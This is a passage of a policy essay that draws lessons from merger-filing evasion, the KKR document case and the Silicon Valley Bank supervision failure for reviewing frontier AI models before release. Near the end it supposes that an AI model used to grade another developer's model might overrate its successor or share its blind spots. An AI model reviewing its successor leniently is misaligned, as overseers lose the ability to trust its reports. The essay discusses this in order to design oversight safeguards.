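In the 1980s, some investors wanted to build up a stake in a company without making a filing that would alert it. They had an investment bank buy the shares and agree to transfer them later. The Justice Department treated the bank as the investors' agent. In 1988, Donald Trump, one of the investors it sued, agreed to pay $750,000.

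A more elaborate scheme followed in 2016, when Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical business by 31 March, too soon for merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and one nonvoting share, while a specially created company held the voting shares until Canon had filed and received clearance. Canon and Toshiba later paid penalties of $2.5 million each. FTC staff then explained that they identify a device for avoidance by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba did need the money, but it got it by the deadline only because the structure delayed Canon's filing.

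In the latest case, the heart-valve maker Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical in July 2024 for $115 million plus possible later payments, when the filing threshold was $119.5 million. It also agreed to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The FTC alleged that the purchase and the investment were one deal worth more than the threshold. One day after buying JC Medical, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor. In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. Edwards maintains that it complied with the law, according to MedTech Dive.

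HSF Kramer argues that companies may lawfully price a deal just under the threshold, even to avoid filing, because the deal really is that small. Edwards got into trouble because of the additional $25 million. The FTC learned of it partly by luck. Squire Patton Boggs reports that the matter came to light during a second-request investigation of a different transaction.

Nvidia's deal with Groq is a harder case for the rule. Groq designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive, president and core engineers. The companies apparently made no merger filing, though the price was about 150 times the current filing threshold. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia suggesting that it might have broken rule 801.90. They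 argued that the licence would be worth much less to anyone else, because Groq's chip design would fall behind without the staff Nvidia had hired. A month earlier, they and Senator Ron Wyden had complained to the antitrust agencies about this deal and five similar ones.

HSF Kramer's case for the companies is that they used two kinds of transaction the Act does not cover. The FTC has long held that a nonexclusive licence is not an asset for filing purposes, and hiring people does not require a filing either. Groq still runs its cloud business and may license its technology to others. Nobody secretly held anything on Nvidia's behalf, and the companies did not plan to change the arrangement after clearance. The agencies can still investigate the deal under ordinary antitrust law. The firm accepts that the answer might differ if a licensor dissolved after granting a supposedly nonexclusive licence.

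That seems the better reading of the present rule. If it is right, Nvidia could obtain much of what made Groq valuable before officials had a chance to review the deal. A rule against shams is a useful backstop, but it will not catch a genuine transaction that the drafters failed to foresee, so an AI law also needs good definitions.

If the law exempts limited testing, a developer could open a model to two million people, call it a "preview", and claim that it had not released anything. The definition of a release should depend on who can use the model, whatever the developer calls it. A law might treat any open sign-up as a release, along with access for more than a fixed number of outside organisations.

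A developer could also try to avoid the duty by releasing a model abroad first. It could offer a hosted model in Canada and block American users during the waiting period, which would keep at least some of them from using it. But if a foreign subsidiary published the weights, Americans could download them within minutes. The duty should therefore apply to a model's first release in any country. It should also follow the model, so that a developer could not sell the weights to a new company with no revenue and let that company publish them. Since any anti-avoidance rule is somewhat vague, developers should be able to describe an unusual plan to the agency in confidence and get a prompt answer.

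### Acting before the wait ends

The oil companies that paid $5.6 million for gun-jumping filed for their deal but then acted as if it had already closed. Verdun agreed in July 2021 to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. The contract required EP to stop work on certain wells immediately and get approval for any spending above $250,000, even in the ordinary course of business (Gibson Dunn's *FTC Secures Record Gun Jumping Penalty* (2025)). Staff from XCL, which had the same management as Verdun, supervised EP's plans for new wells and helped manage its customers in Utah. Verdun and EP also coordinated prices for customers in Texas.

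According to the FTC, EP then ran short of oil to sell while the country faced shortages and high prices. The companies were in violation for 94 days, until they changed the contract in October. The deal also had competition problems, and the FTC later made the companies sell EP's entire Utah business.

The buyers together paid $2.8 million, and EP paid the same. That is about $29,800 a day for each side, or 58% of the maximum at the time. Gibson Dunn observes that many of the approval rights in the contract are typical of oil and gas deals. Buyers need some protection against a seller that neglects the business before closing, so protection and control differ partly in degree.

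The nearest equivalent for a model would be to let paying customers use it during the waiting period and call it testing. A clear definition of release can cover that. Prolonged internal use is harder to address, because most of the proposed laws allow it. Tarnbrook's employees had been using Heron 3 for 70 days when the company filed. A company could also stretch the word "internal" to cover contractors, subsidiaries, or a customer's engineers on temporary assignment.

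A simple countermeasure is to require a short notice after a fixed amount of internal use, for example 30 days or 500 users, whichever comes first. The developer could keep using the model. Under the 30-day limit alone, Tarnbrook would have had to tell the government about Heron 3 by 4 March, 40 days before it filed. Anyone not on the developer's payroll should count as an outside user unless they are using the model only to test it. Officials could later check the dates against access logs.

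### Incomplete and altered papers

Internal documents are among the most useful parts of a merger filing, so companies have a motive to leave out the most damaging ones. The largest case concerns KKR, a private equity firm that has had to make more than 100 merger filings since 2021. In January 2025 the Department of Justice sued KKR, alleging violations in at least 16 deals over two years (*United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc*, 2025). According to the department, KKR altered documents in eight deals, omitted required ones in ten, and made no filing in two, with some deals falling into more than one group. Together the deals were worth more than $24.7 billion, according to a Bloomberg count in Claims Journal (2026).

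One of them was KKR's planned $300 million purchase of TalentNeuron, which analyses labour-market data. KKR already owned TalentNeuron's most significant competitor. Its filing in March 2022 contained only two internal documents, so few that the Justice Department became suspicious. When KKR refiled in April, it added a report on the benefits of merging the two businesses. Its investment committee had received that report on the day of the first filing, just before a committee member certified the filing as complete. A subpoena later produced three more documents, and KKR abandoned the deal.

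The complaint also quotes messages from KKR staff. A partner told a subordinate to revise a chart "for HSR purposes", and the subordinate deleted material about "Competitive Behavior". On another deal, an employee collecting documents wrote that she had "always been told less is more". On a third, an executive advised against sending certain papers even to KKR's own antitrust lawyers.

KKR denied the claims. It called any omissions "minor, unintentional and irrelevant", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Record DOJ Penalty for Alleged “Systemic” HSR Violation*. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2025), KKR argued that the HSR Act requires only a reasonable number of important documents, and that the FTC's rules were vague and its guidance inconsistent. It also blamed its outside lawyers for part of the TalentNeuron filing. Neither agency has claimed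 that any of the acquisitions reduced competition. This is no defence, because the Act also applies to harmless deals, but it is a fair point about the size of the penalty.

The parties announced a settlement on 26 August 2026. KKR agreed to pay $250 million and admitted nothing. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) quotes an official who described the penalty as more than 20 times any earlier one under the Act. The government had asked for more than $650 million. The settlement also ended a criminal investigation.

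The court approved the parties' stipulation two days later (Medina, Whittaker and Lang (2026), in *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*), but that is a procedural step. The judge can approve the final judgment only after a public comment period of at least 60 days, which could not begin until the government published the proposed terms on 4 September. KKR has 30 days to pay once the judge enters the judgment, according to *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). In October the EU antitrust enforcer escalated a case against KKR over possibly misleading information in the EU's 2024 review of a $23.7 billion deal (Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*).

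An AI developer could delete paragraphs from a safety memo in the same way. It could also mislead officials with genuine test results by choosing which ones to send. Suppose a law requires a full filing for any model that hacks at least 20 of 40 networks in a test, and a model has a 60% chance of doing so in any one run. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6^5) that the reported score will be below 20 and the model will avoid the full filing.

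The best protection is to require the developer to submit its test plan before testing starts and then report every run, including those it abandoned. Officials should repeat a sample of the tests themselves and check that the developer gave the model good tools and enough time.

The developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of each paper when it goes to the board. If someone later shortened the paper for the filing, the fingerprints would not match. A person outside the team that wants to launch should collect the papers, because lawyers can only check what they receive. Employees who report a missing memo also need legal protection, because they may be the only people who have seen both the original papers and the filing.

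### Looking small on the reporting date

A bank that reports its financial position as of the last day of a quarter has a reason to make that position look better on that day. Bankers call this practice window dressing. The investment bank Lehman Brothers did it on a large scale before it failed in 2008. Near the end of a quarter, it exchanged assets for cash, treated the exchanges as sales, and used the cash to pay down debts. It took the assets back a few days later. In the second quarter of 2008, this temporarily removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet.

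Banks continued the practice after the crisis where the rules still allowed it. Regulators limit how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, and in several countries they measured this only at the end of the quarter. The economist Benjamin Munyan found that non-US banks cut their borrowing in one large American market by an average of $170 billion at quarter-ends. American banks had to report an average for the quarter, so they had much less to gain from cutting their borrowing for a few days.

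The quarterly reports proposed for AI developers could have the same weakness. Suppose a developer must report the share of AI-written code that a person has checked. It checks 5% each week for 12 weeks, then assigns extra staff and checks 60% in the last week. A snapshot at the end of the quarter would show 60%. If the amount of code is the same every week, the average for the quarter is (12 × 5 + 60) ÷ 13, or about 9%.

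Developers should therefore report averages for the whole quarter, taken from automatic logs, and the figure for the worst week. The agency could also ask for the figures on a date it picks afterwards. This suits staffing, computing power and internal use, but would work less well for test results, which do not accumulate from day to day.

### What a day of violation costs

A company considering skipping a waiting period will compare the likely fine with what it would lose by waiting. Suppose a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has a new model that would raise sales by 10%, or $2 billion a year. If half of that goes to running the model and other costs, the model adds $1 billion a year in profit, or about $2.74 million a day. A 30-day wait would cost the developer about $82 million.

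The table compares this with the daily penalties in the HSR Act and the two bills. The last column is $82 million divided by the daily penalty. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period, so its rows show the effect of those penalties if Congress attached them to one.

| Penalty | Amount per day | Share of a day's added profit | Days of violation before the fine exceeds the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSR Act, maximum in January 2025 | $51,744 | 2% | 1,589 |
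| S. 5061, minimum | $100,000 | 4% | 822 |
| FRONTIER Act, most reporting duties, maximum | $1 million | 37% | 83 |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders, maximum | $10 million | 365% | 9 |

At the maximum HSR rate, the violation would have to last more than four years before the fines exceeded our developer's gain. Courts and agencies do not always impose the maximum. According to the National Law Review, Edwards paid about $13,870 a day, roughly a quarter of the maximum, and Canon and Toshiba each paid about $31,646 a day, or three-quarters. At Edwards's rate, the fines would take 16 years to exceed the developer's gain.

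Daily fines can grow large in merger cases because the violations last a long time and there may be many of them. The $650 million the government sought from KKR equals about 12,560 days at the maximum rate, or 785 days for each of the 16 deals. An AI model may be out of date within a year. If the violation ended when the developer replaced the model after 365 days, the fine would be at most $19 million at the HSR rate and at least $36.5 million under S. 5061. Under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum, it could reach $365 million, well above the $82 million the developer saved. But if the developer put its chance of being caught at only one in four, the expected fine would be about $91 million, not much more than that saving.

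These figures are rough. Some customers would buy the model a month later, so the delay might cost less than $82 million. If a rival launched first, the delay might cost much more. Companies also worry about their reputation, lawsuits and relations with the government, so a low fine does not mean every company would cheat. A court could also impose a fine above the minimum in S. 5061.

That bill's seven-day period for correcting violations is another weakness. A developer could launch a model without giving the NSA access, receive a warning 20 days later, and withdraw the model on the last permitted day. It would have earned 27 days of profit, about $74 million, and might owe nothing. The developer would still have to go through the review with the model off the market, but it might have beaten a competitor by then.

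The fine for releasing a model early should at least take away the profit from doing so. A law could set the fine at the extra profit from the early days plus a daily amount, or allow a fine of up to a set share of worldwide revenue, as the EU does. The EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million for this developer. Late or careless paperwork deserves a much smaller fine.

Even when a fine is large, the people who made the decision may not pay it. KKR's spokesperson said that outside law firms would reimburse the whole $250 million and the fine would have no financial effect on the firm, its funds or its investors (White & Case's *HSR compliance* (2026)). Lawyers who gave bad advice should perhaps pay for it, but an executive who expects somebody else to pay has less reason to be careful. Whoever signs an AI filing should therefore be personally liable for knowingly false statements in it.

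The Edwards settlement includes a cheaper and possibly more effective remedy. For five years, Edwards must give the FTC advance notice before buying any stake in a firm that makes or is testing the same kind of heart valve, even if the deal is too small to require a filing. A developer that dodges the duty could similarly have to file every new model for five years, including those the compute screen would exempt.

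## Whether reviewers can keep up

Large fines and careful definitions achieve little if nobody has time to read the filings, or if those who do read them don't act. Merger reviewers have to find a few harmful deals among about 2,000 a year, while bank examiners watch a small number of large firms closely. AI reviewers' job would be more like the examiners', because few companies train frontier models.

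### Sorting two thousand deals

These FTC and DOJ figures cover deals where the agencies could have issued a second request. The fiscal year starts in October.

| Fiscal year | Eligible deals | Second requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,772 | 54 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 1,992 | 51 | 2.6% |
| 2018 | 2,028 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 2,030 | 61 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 1,580 | 48 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 3,413 | 66 | 1.9% |
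| 2022 | 3,029 | 47 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,735 | 37 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 1,973 | 59 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 1,944 | 41 | 2.1% |

In 2021 the number of eligible deals more than doubled, but second requests rose by only 38%. At the 2020 rate, the agencies would have issued about 104 second requests in 2021 and 92 in 2022, instead of 66 and 47. This suggests that the agencies can run only so many full investigations at once. It does not prove that they missed harmful deals, because some of the extra deals may have been simpler than usual.

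The agencies therefore depend on a quick first sort. In 2025 they received about eight eligible deals per working day and, for most, had 30 days to review each one. Size is one clue, but reviewers who had looked only at deals worth more than $10 billion would have missed 37 of the year's 41 second requests. The agencies opened initial investigations into 10 of the 19 deals above that size and only 27 of the 542 worth less than $300 million, yet each group produced four second requests.

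Most second requests do not lead to a challenge either. Akin Gump (2026) counted 17 enforcement actions that the agencies reported in 2024 and 16 in 2025, while second requests averaged about 52 a year from 2021 to 2024. The blog post *2025 HSR Report Shows Return of Consent Decrees* (2026) reports that, by the agencies' own count, they acted against 18 deals in fiscal year 2025, fewer than the year before.

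Merging companies pay filing fees that more than cover this work. The fees ranged from $30,000 to $2.39 million per deal in 2025 and raised $564 million. The FTC spent $218 million on antitrust and the Justice Department spent $244 million, and those totals include cases unrelated to mergers. Congress restructured the fees in 2022, and the new scale raised about $254 million more than the old one would have. Yet the two agencies together spent about 10% less on antitrust than in the previous year. Congress controls how much of the money they may spend, so higher fees do not automatically pay for more staff.

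### What the examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners have no such sorting problem, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) still failed on 10 March 2023, when examiners already knew about many of its problems.

SVB served technology and life-science companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as investors put money into those companies. According to Tarullo, 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, compared with about 45% across the industry. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of these bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed it.

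The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of 12 regional Reserve Banks, supervised SVB under the oversight of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. The Board reviewed its own performance and, unusually, published many of the confidential documents. The dates below come from the review's *Executive Summary* and its chapter on supervision.

| Date | What examiners knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
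| November 2021 | SVB was badly prepared for a loss of deposits | Sent six findings, two of them urgent, but left its liquidity rating at 1, the best score |
| May 2022 | The board, risk managers and internal auditors were not doing their jobs properly | Sent three urgent findings |
| July 2022 | SVB failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
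| August 2022 | Management was below standard | Cut the overall rating from 2 to 3 and planned an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | SVB's interest-rate model was unreliable | Sent one finding and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Warned senior officials in a memo |
| February 2023 | SVB had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Board |
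| 10 March 2023 | SVB had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks | The agreement was still a draft |

The August 2022 downgrade was the first since at least 2017. In the sixteen months between the liquidity findings and SVB's failure, the examiners never forced the bank to fix the problem.

The findings and ratings were secret, so customers and investors could not press the bank or its supervisors to act on them. But secrecy does not explain everything, because the bond losses were public. Tarullo points out that bank analysts knew about the losses, but large depositors mostly did not react until SVB announced it needed capital.

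Officials who could read the secret files did not correct the problem either. In 2022, Board staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the SVB team's ability (the Federal Reserve published these ratings too). An AI agency could fail in the same way if only colleagues who had taken part in the decisions checked its reviewers.

### Too few examiners, or too little will?

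SVB's managers were mainly to blame for the bank's failure. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that they had pursued growth without the controls it required. It is harder to say why the examiners let this continue, and the possible explanations lead to quite different remedies.

Staffing was clearly part of the problem. Examiners' scheduled hours on SVB fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, while the bank grew rapidly. About eight people supervised it until 2021. The Board then approved a team of 20, but only 15 were in place at the end of 2022. Many of the earlier examiners had mainly worked on smaller banks. Across the Federal Reserve, supervisory staff fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022 while bank assets grew by 37%. The inspector general also concluded that managers had assigned too few examiners, as The American Prospect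 (2026) reported.

Examiners did not consider interest rates a material risk until late 2022, and a larger or more experienced team might have seen the danger earlier. But lack of staff is a poor explanation for what happened with liquidity, because examiners had already found that weakness and written it down.

The problem here looks more like a lack of will. In late 2021 SVB's supervisory team considered lowering the bank's governance rating. Board staff granted a waiver to delay the rating so that supervisors could gather more support for a downgrade (Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*). Officials were reluctant to reverse a satisfactory rating that was only months old. Examiners also told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required it. In 2021 they warned SVB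 of an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

Michael Barr, who led the review, was a Biden appointee, and the policies it criticised came from a Trump appointee, so I would be somewhat cautious about how much those policies mattered. The pattern is also older than the policies. In 2011 the inspector general studied 35 bank failures and found that many examiners saw the main risks but did not act in time, according to the Federal Reserve.

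Lack of authority explains less, because the examiners could issue findings and lower ratings. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the July 2022 shortfall had broken a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding. But a long chain of people had to agree before the examiners could use their powers. The San Francisco Fed needed approval from Board staff for any enforcement action against a bank of SVB's size, and in practice sought their agreement on ratings as well.

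The rules were also weaker. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to act whatever the examiners thought. Feldberg, Mott and Cetina stress the role of the weaker rules in their 2025 article *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*.

Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, gave a different account in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that examiners already had ample tools and had turned into something like management consultants. His group has an interest in lighter supervision, but the list of open findings partly supports him. By my count, 13 of the 31 were about computer systems, data or access controls, and only one was about interest-rate risk. Tarullo also thinks the examiners paid too much attention to how SVB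 managed its liquidity and too little to how much it had.

Tarullo's own explanation is career incentives. Agency leaders cannot watch every examination, so they issue lists of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe even if the bank later fails for some other reason, while one who pursues an unlisted worry risks a public rebuff. Supervisors have told him that a bank failure seems remote, but displeasing their superiors has immediate consequences. He doubts the more familiar theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired, since banks have good reason to hire rigorous people. He also warns against reading too much into failures, because the public rarely hears about the banks that good supervision saved.

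The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, produced two reports. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes them, like the Federal Reserve's, as focusing on slow escalation and earlier cuts in oversight. The GAO recommended a clearer process for escalating concerns. Tarullo expects this to help only slightly, but it would at least leave a record of who decided to wait.

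That record would be useful in AI review. If testers report a serious weakness in a model, a named senior official should have to act on it or reject it in writing within, say, five working days. A 30-day limit would prevent officials from spending seven months on a draft.

### Bank supervision after SVB

The agencies have since reduced their staff and the scope of their supervision. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut supervision staff by 30%, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Tarullo cites. The OCC and FDIC have proposed to concentrate on practices likely to cause a bank material financial harm. The Federal Reserve has also limited reviews that compare the same practice across several banks.

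Under one change, a large bank's parent company can now count as "well managed" despite a deficient governance rating, provided that its capital and liquidity ratings are satisfactory. SVB's parent had that combination of ratings in August 2022, seven months before the bank failed. The new rule would have made a justified warning easier to ignore, though current leaders have a fair point that examiners sometimes fuss over paperwork.

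### Who would review the models

CAISI is the obvious federal reviewer, but it began small. In fiscal year 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The two antitrust agencies together spend $10 million on antitrust in about eight days.

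CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's models show that it can do serious technical work, but the weights of those models were already public, so it could test them at its own pace. When CAISI tests an unreleased American model, it has to work to the developer's launch date, with whatever access the developer agrees to give.

The NSA has far more people, though its budget and staff numbers are classified. It is well suited to testing whether a model can break into networks, and under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models are covered. It has less reason to have expertise in biological risks or loss of control. It also has a conflict of interest. Because it breaks into foreign networks, it may want to use the model it is reviewing, and might prefer that some of the flaws it finds stay unfixed.

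California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, whose main work is preparing for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary without company names. SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or delay a release. Its staff could ask the developer questions or alert the attorney general about a worrying quarterly summary, but only if someone in the office can recognise one.

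### How many people the work would take

We can roughly estimate reviewers' workload under two versions of an advance-notice law. The narrow version would cover only new models, and seven developers would make 20 full filings a year in total. The broad version would have a lower compute threshold and also cover distilled models and large updates, so 25 developers would make 60 full filings a year in total. In both versions, 15% of full filings would go to a second stage.

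We assume that a full filing takes six reviewers four weeks and that a second stage takes eight reviewers five more weeks. We also assume that one reviewer can handle a short notice in a day and a developer's quarterly report in a week.

| Task | Reviewer-weeks each | Narrow: number | Narrow: weeks | Broad: number | Broad: weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short notices | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 200 | 40 |
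| Full filings | 24 | 20 | 480 | 60 | 1,440 |
| Second stages | 40 | 3 | 120 | 9 | 360 |
| Quarterly reports | 1 | 28 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | | 636 | | 1,940 |

If each reviewer spends 40 weeks a year on cases and the rest on leave, training and building new tests, the narrow law would require 16 reviewers and the broad one 49. Full filings account for most of the work under both laws. If each full filing took twice as long, the narrow law would require 28 reviewers.

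Some months would be busier than these averages suggest, because developers tend to launch at similar times, partly in response to one another. If six of the 20 filings arrived in the same month, the agency would need 36 testers, more than twice its average. Merger reviewers have faced large swings in workload, with companies reporting 57 deals in May 2020 and 575 in November 2021. An AI agency staffed for the average could test two of the six models properly but would have to rush the other four or let their waiting periods run out.

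Even 49 people is few compared with bank supervision, where the Federal Reserve alone had about 3,700 staff in 2022. Recruiting qualified people would be harder than paying for the posts, because federal rules cap most salaries at around $200,000 and AI companies pay good researchers several times that. Congress lets the bank regulators set their own pay scales, and a body reviewing AI models would need the same freedom.

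### Filing fees

Filing fees could cover the cost of review. Suppose the agency under the narrow law employs 36 people, enough for the busy month, at $400,000 each, and spends $500,000 on computing for each full filing. With 20 full filings a year, the total is $24.4 million, or $1.22 million per filing, about half the top merger fee. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford that fee, but it would take 6% of annual revenue from a start-up with sales of $20 million. The fee should rise with the developer's size, as merger fees rise with the size of the deal.

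An agency funded by the companies it reviews may come to depend on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings banks, with up to 15% of its revenue coming from Washington Mutual. It supervised that bank leniently until the bank failed, and Congress later abolished the agency. If seven AI developers shared the cost of a review agency equally, each would provide about 14% of its budget, close to Washington Mutual's share.

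The safest arrangement is for fees to go to the Treasury and for Congress to set the agency's budget several years ahead. The agency would then lose no funding if a developer withdrew a model or left the country. Developers should also not be able to choose their reviewer, the way savings banks could escape a strict regulator by changing their charter.

### Borrowed staff and outside evaluators

Developers could lend engineers to testers, as Anthropic has offered to do. This would save testers a lot of time, because the people who built a model know how to connect it to tools and why a test has crashed. But an engineer who expects to return to the company has a reason to explain away a bad result, and one who worked on a rival's model could take its secrets back to their employer. Lent engineers should therefore help only with their own employer's model, and should not choose the tests, grade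 them or write the findings.

Licensed outside evaluators, like the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, could add capacity faster than government hiring. They can pay market salaries and move staff between clients in a busy month. Their weakness is that the developer usually chooses and pays them. Before 2008, banks likewise chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

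There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays reviewers makes a difference. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories that had to hire private pollution auditors. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

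An AI agency could copy most of this. It could assign evaluators itself, pay them from the filing fees and repeat a sample of their tests. Random assignment would be less effective if only three or four firms were qualified, because a developer would soon know them all, and their staff might hope to work for the developer one day. The agency would also need enough skilled staff to tell a good evaluation from a bad one, so outside evaluators can supplement government testers but not replace them.

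### Using AI to review AI

Tarullo thinks AI may be the best hope for bank supervision. He suggests that the agencies build a model that reads everything they hold on a bank and flags possible dangers, including ones that aren't on anyone's list of priorities. Examiners would investigate each flag and record what they decided, and their superiors would record whether they agreed. The software would keep flagging an issue that an examiner might leave alone to protect their career. He admits the idea is speculative.

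Software could save time in AI model reviews by reading transcripts and grading answers. If these tasks take eight of the 24 weeks for a full filing and software cuts that time by three-quarters, the filing would take 18 weeks, and the narrow law would need 13 people instead of 16. This modest saving would help, but the greater benefit would probably be more thorough testing, because software can read every transcript while people have time for only a sample.

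The best reviewing software would probably come from one of the companies under review, which creates an unusual risk of capture. A model might overrate its successor or share its blind spots, and its developer might learn what the government was looking for. Reviewers should use models from at least two other developers, run them on government machines, and have people regrade a sample. They should also plant some known failures among the transcripts to measure how many the software misses.

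Advance notice doesn't help if people ignore the warnings. Tarullo notes that a model used by Federal Reserve staff in Washington had already indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB, and that nobody appears to have followed up.
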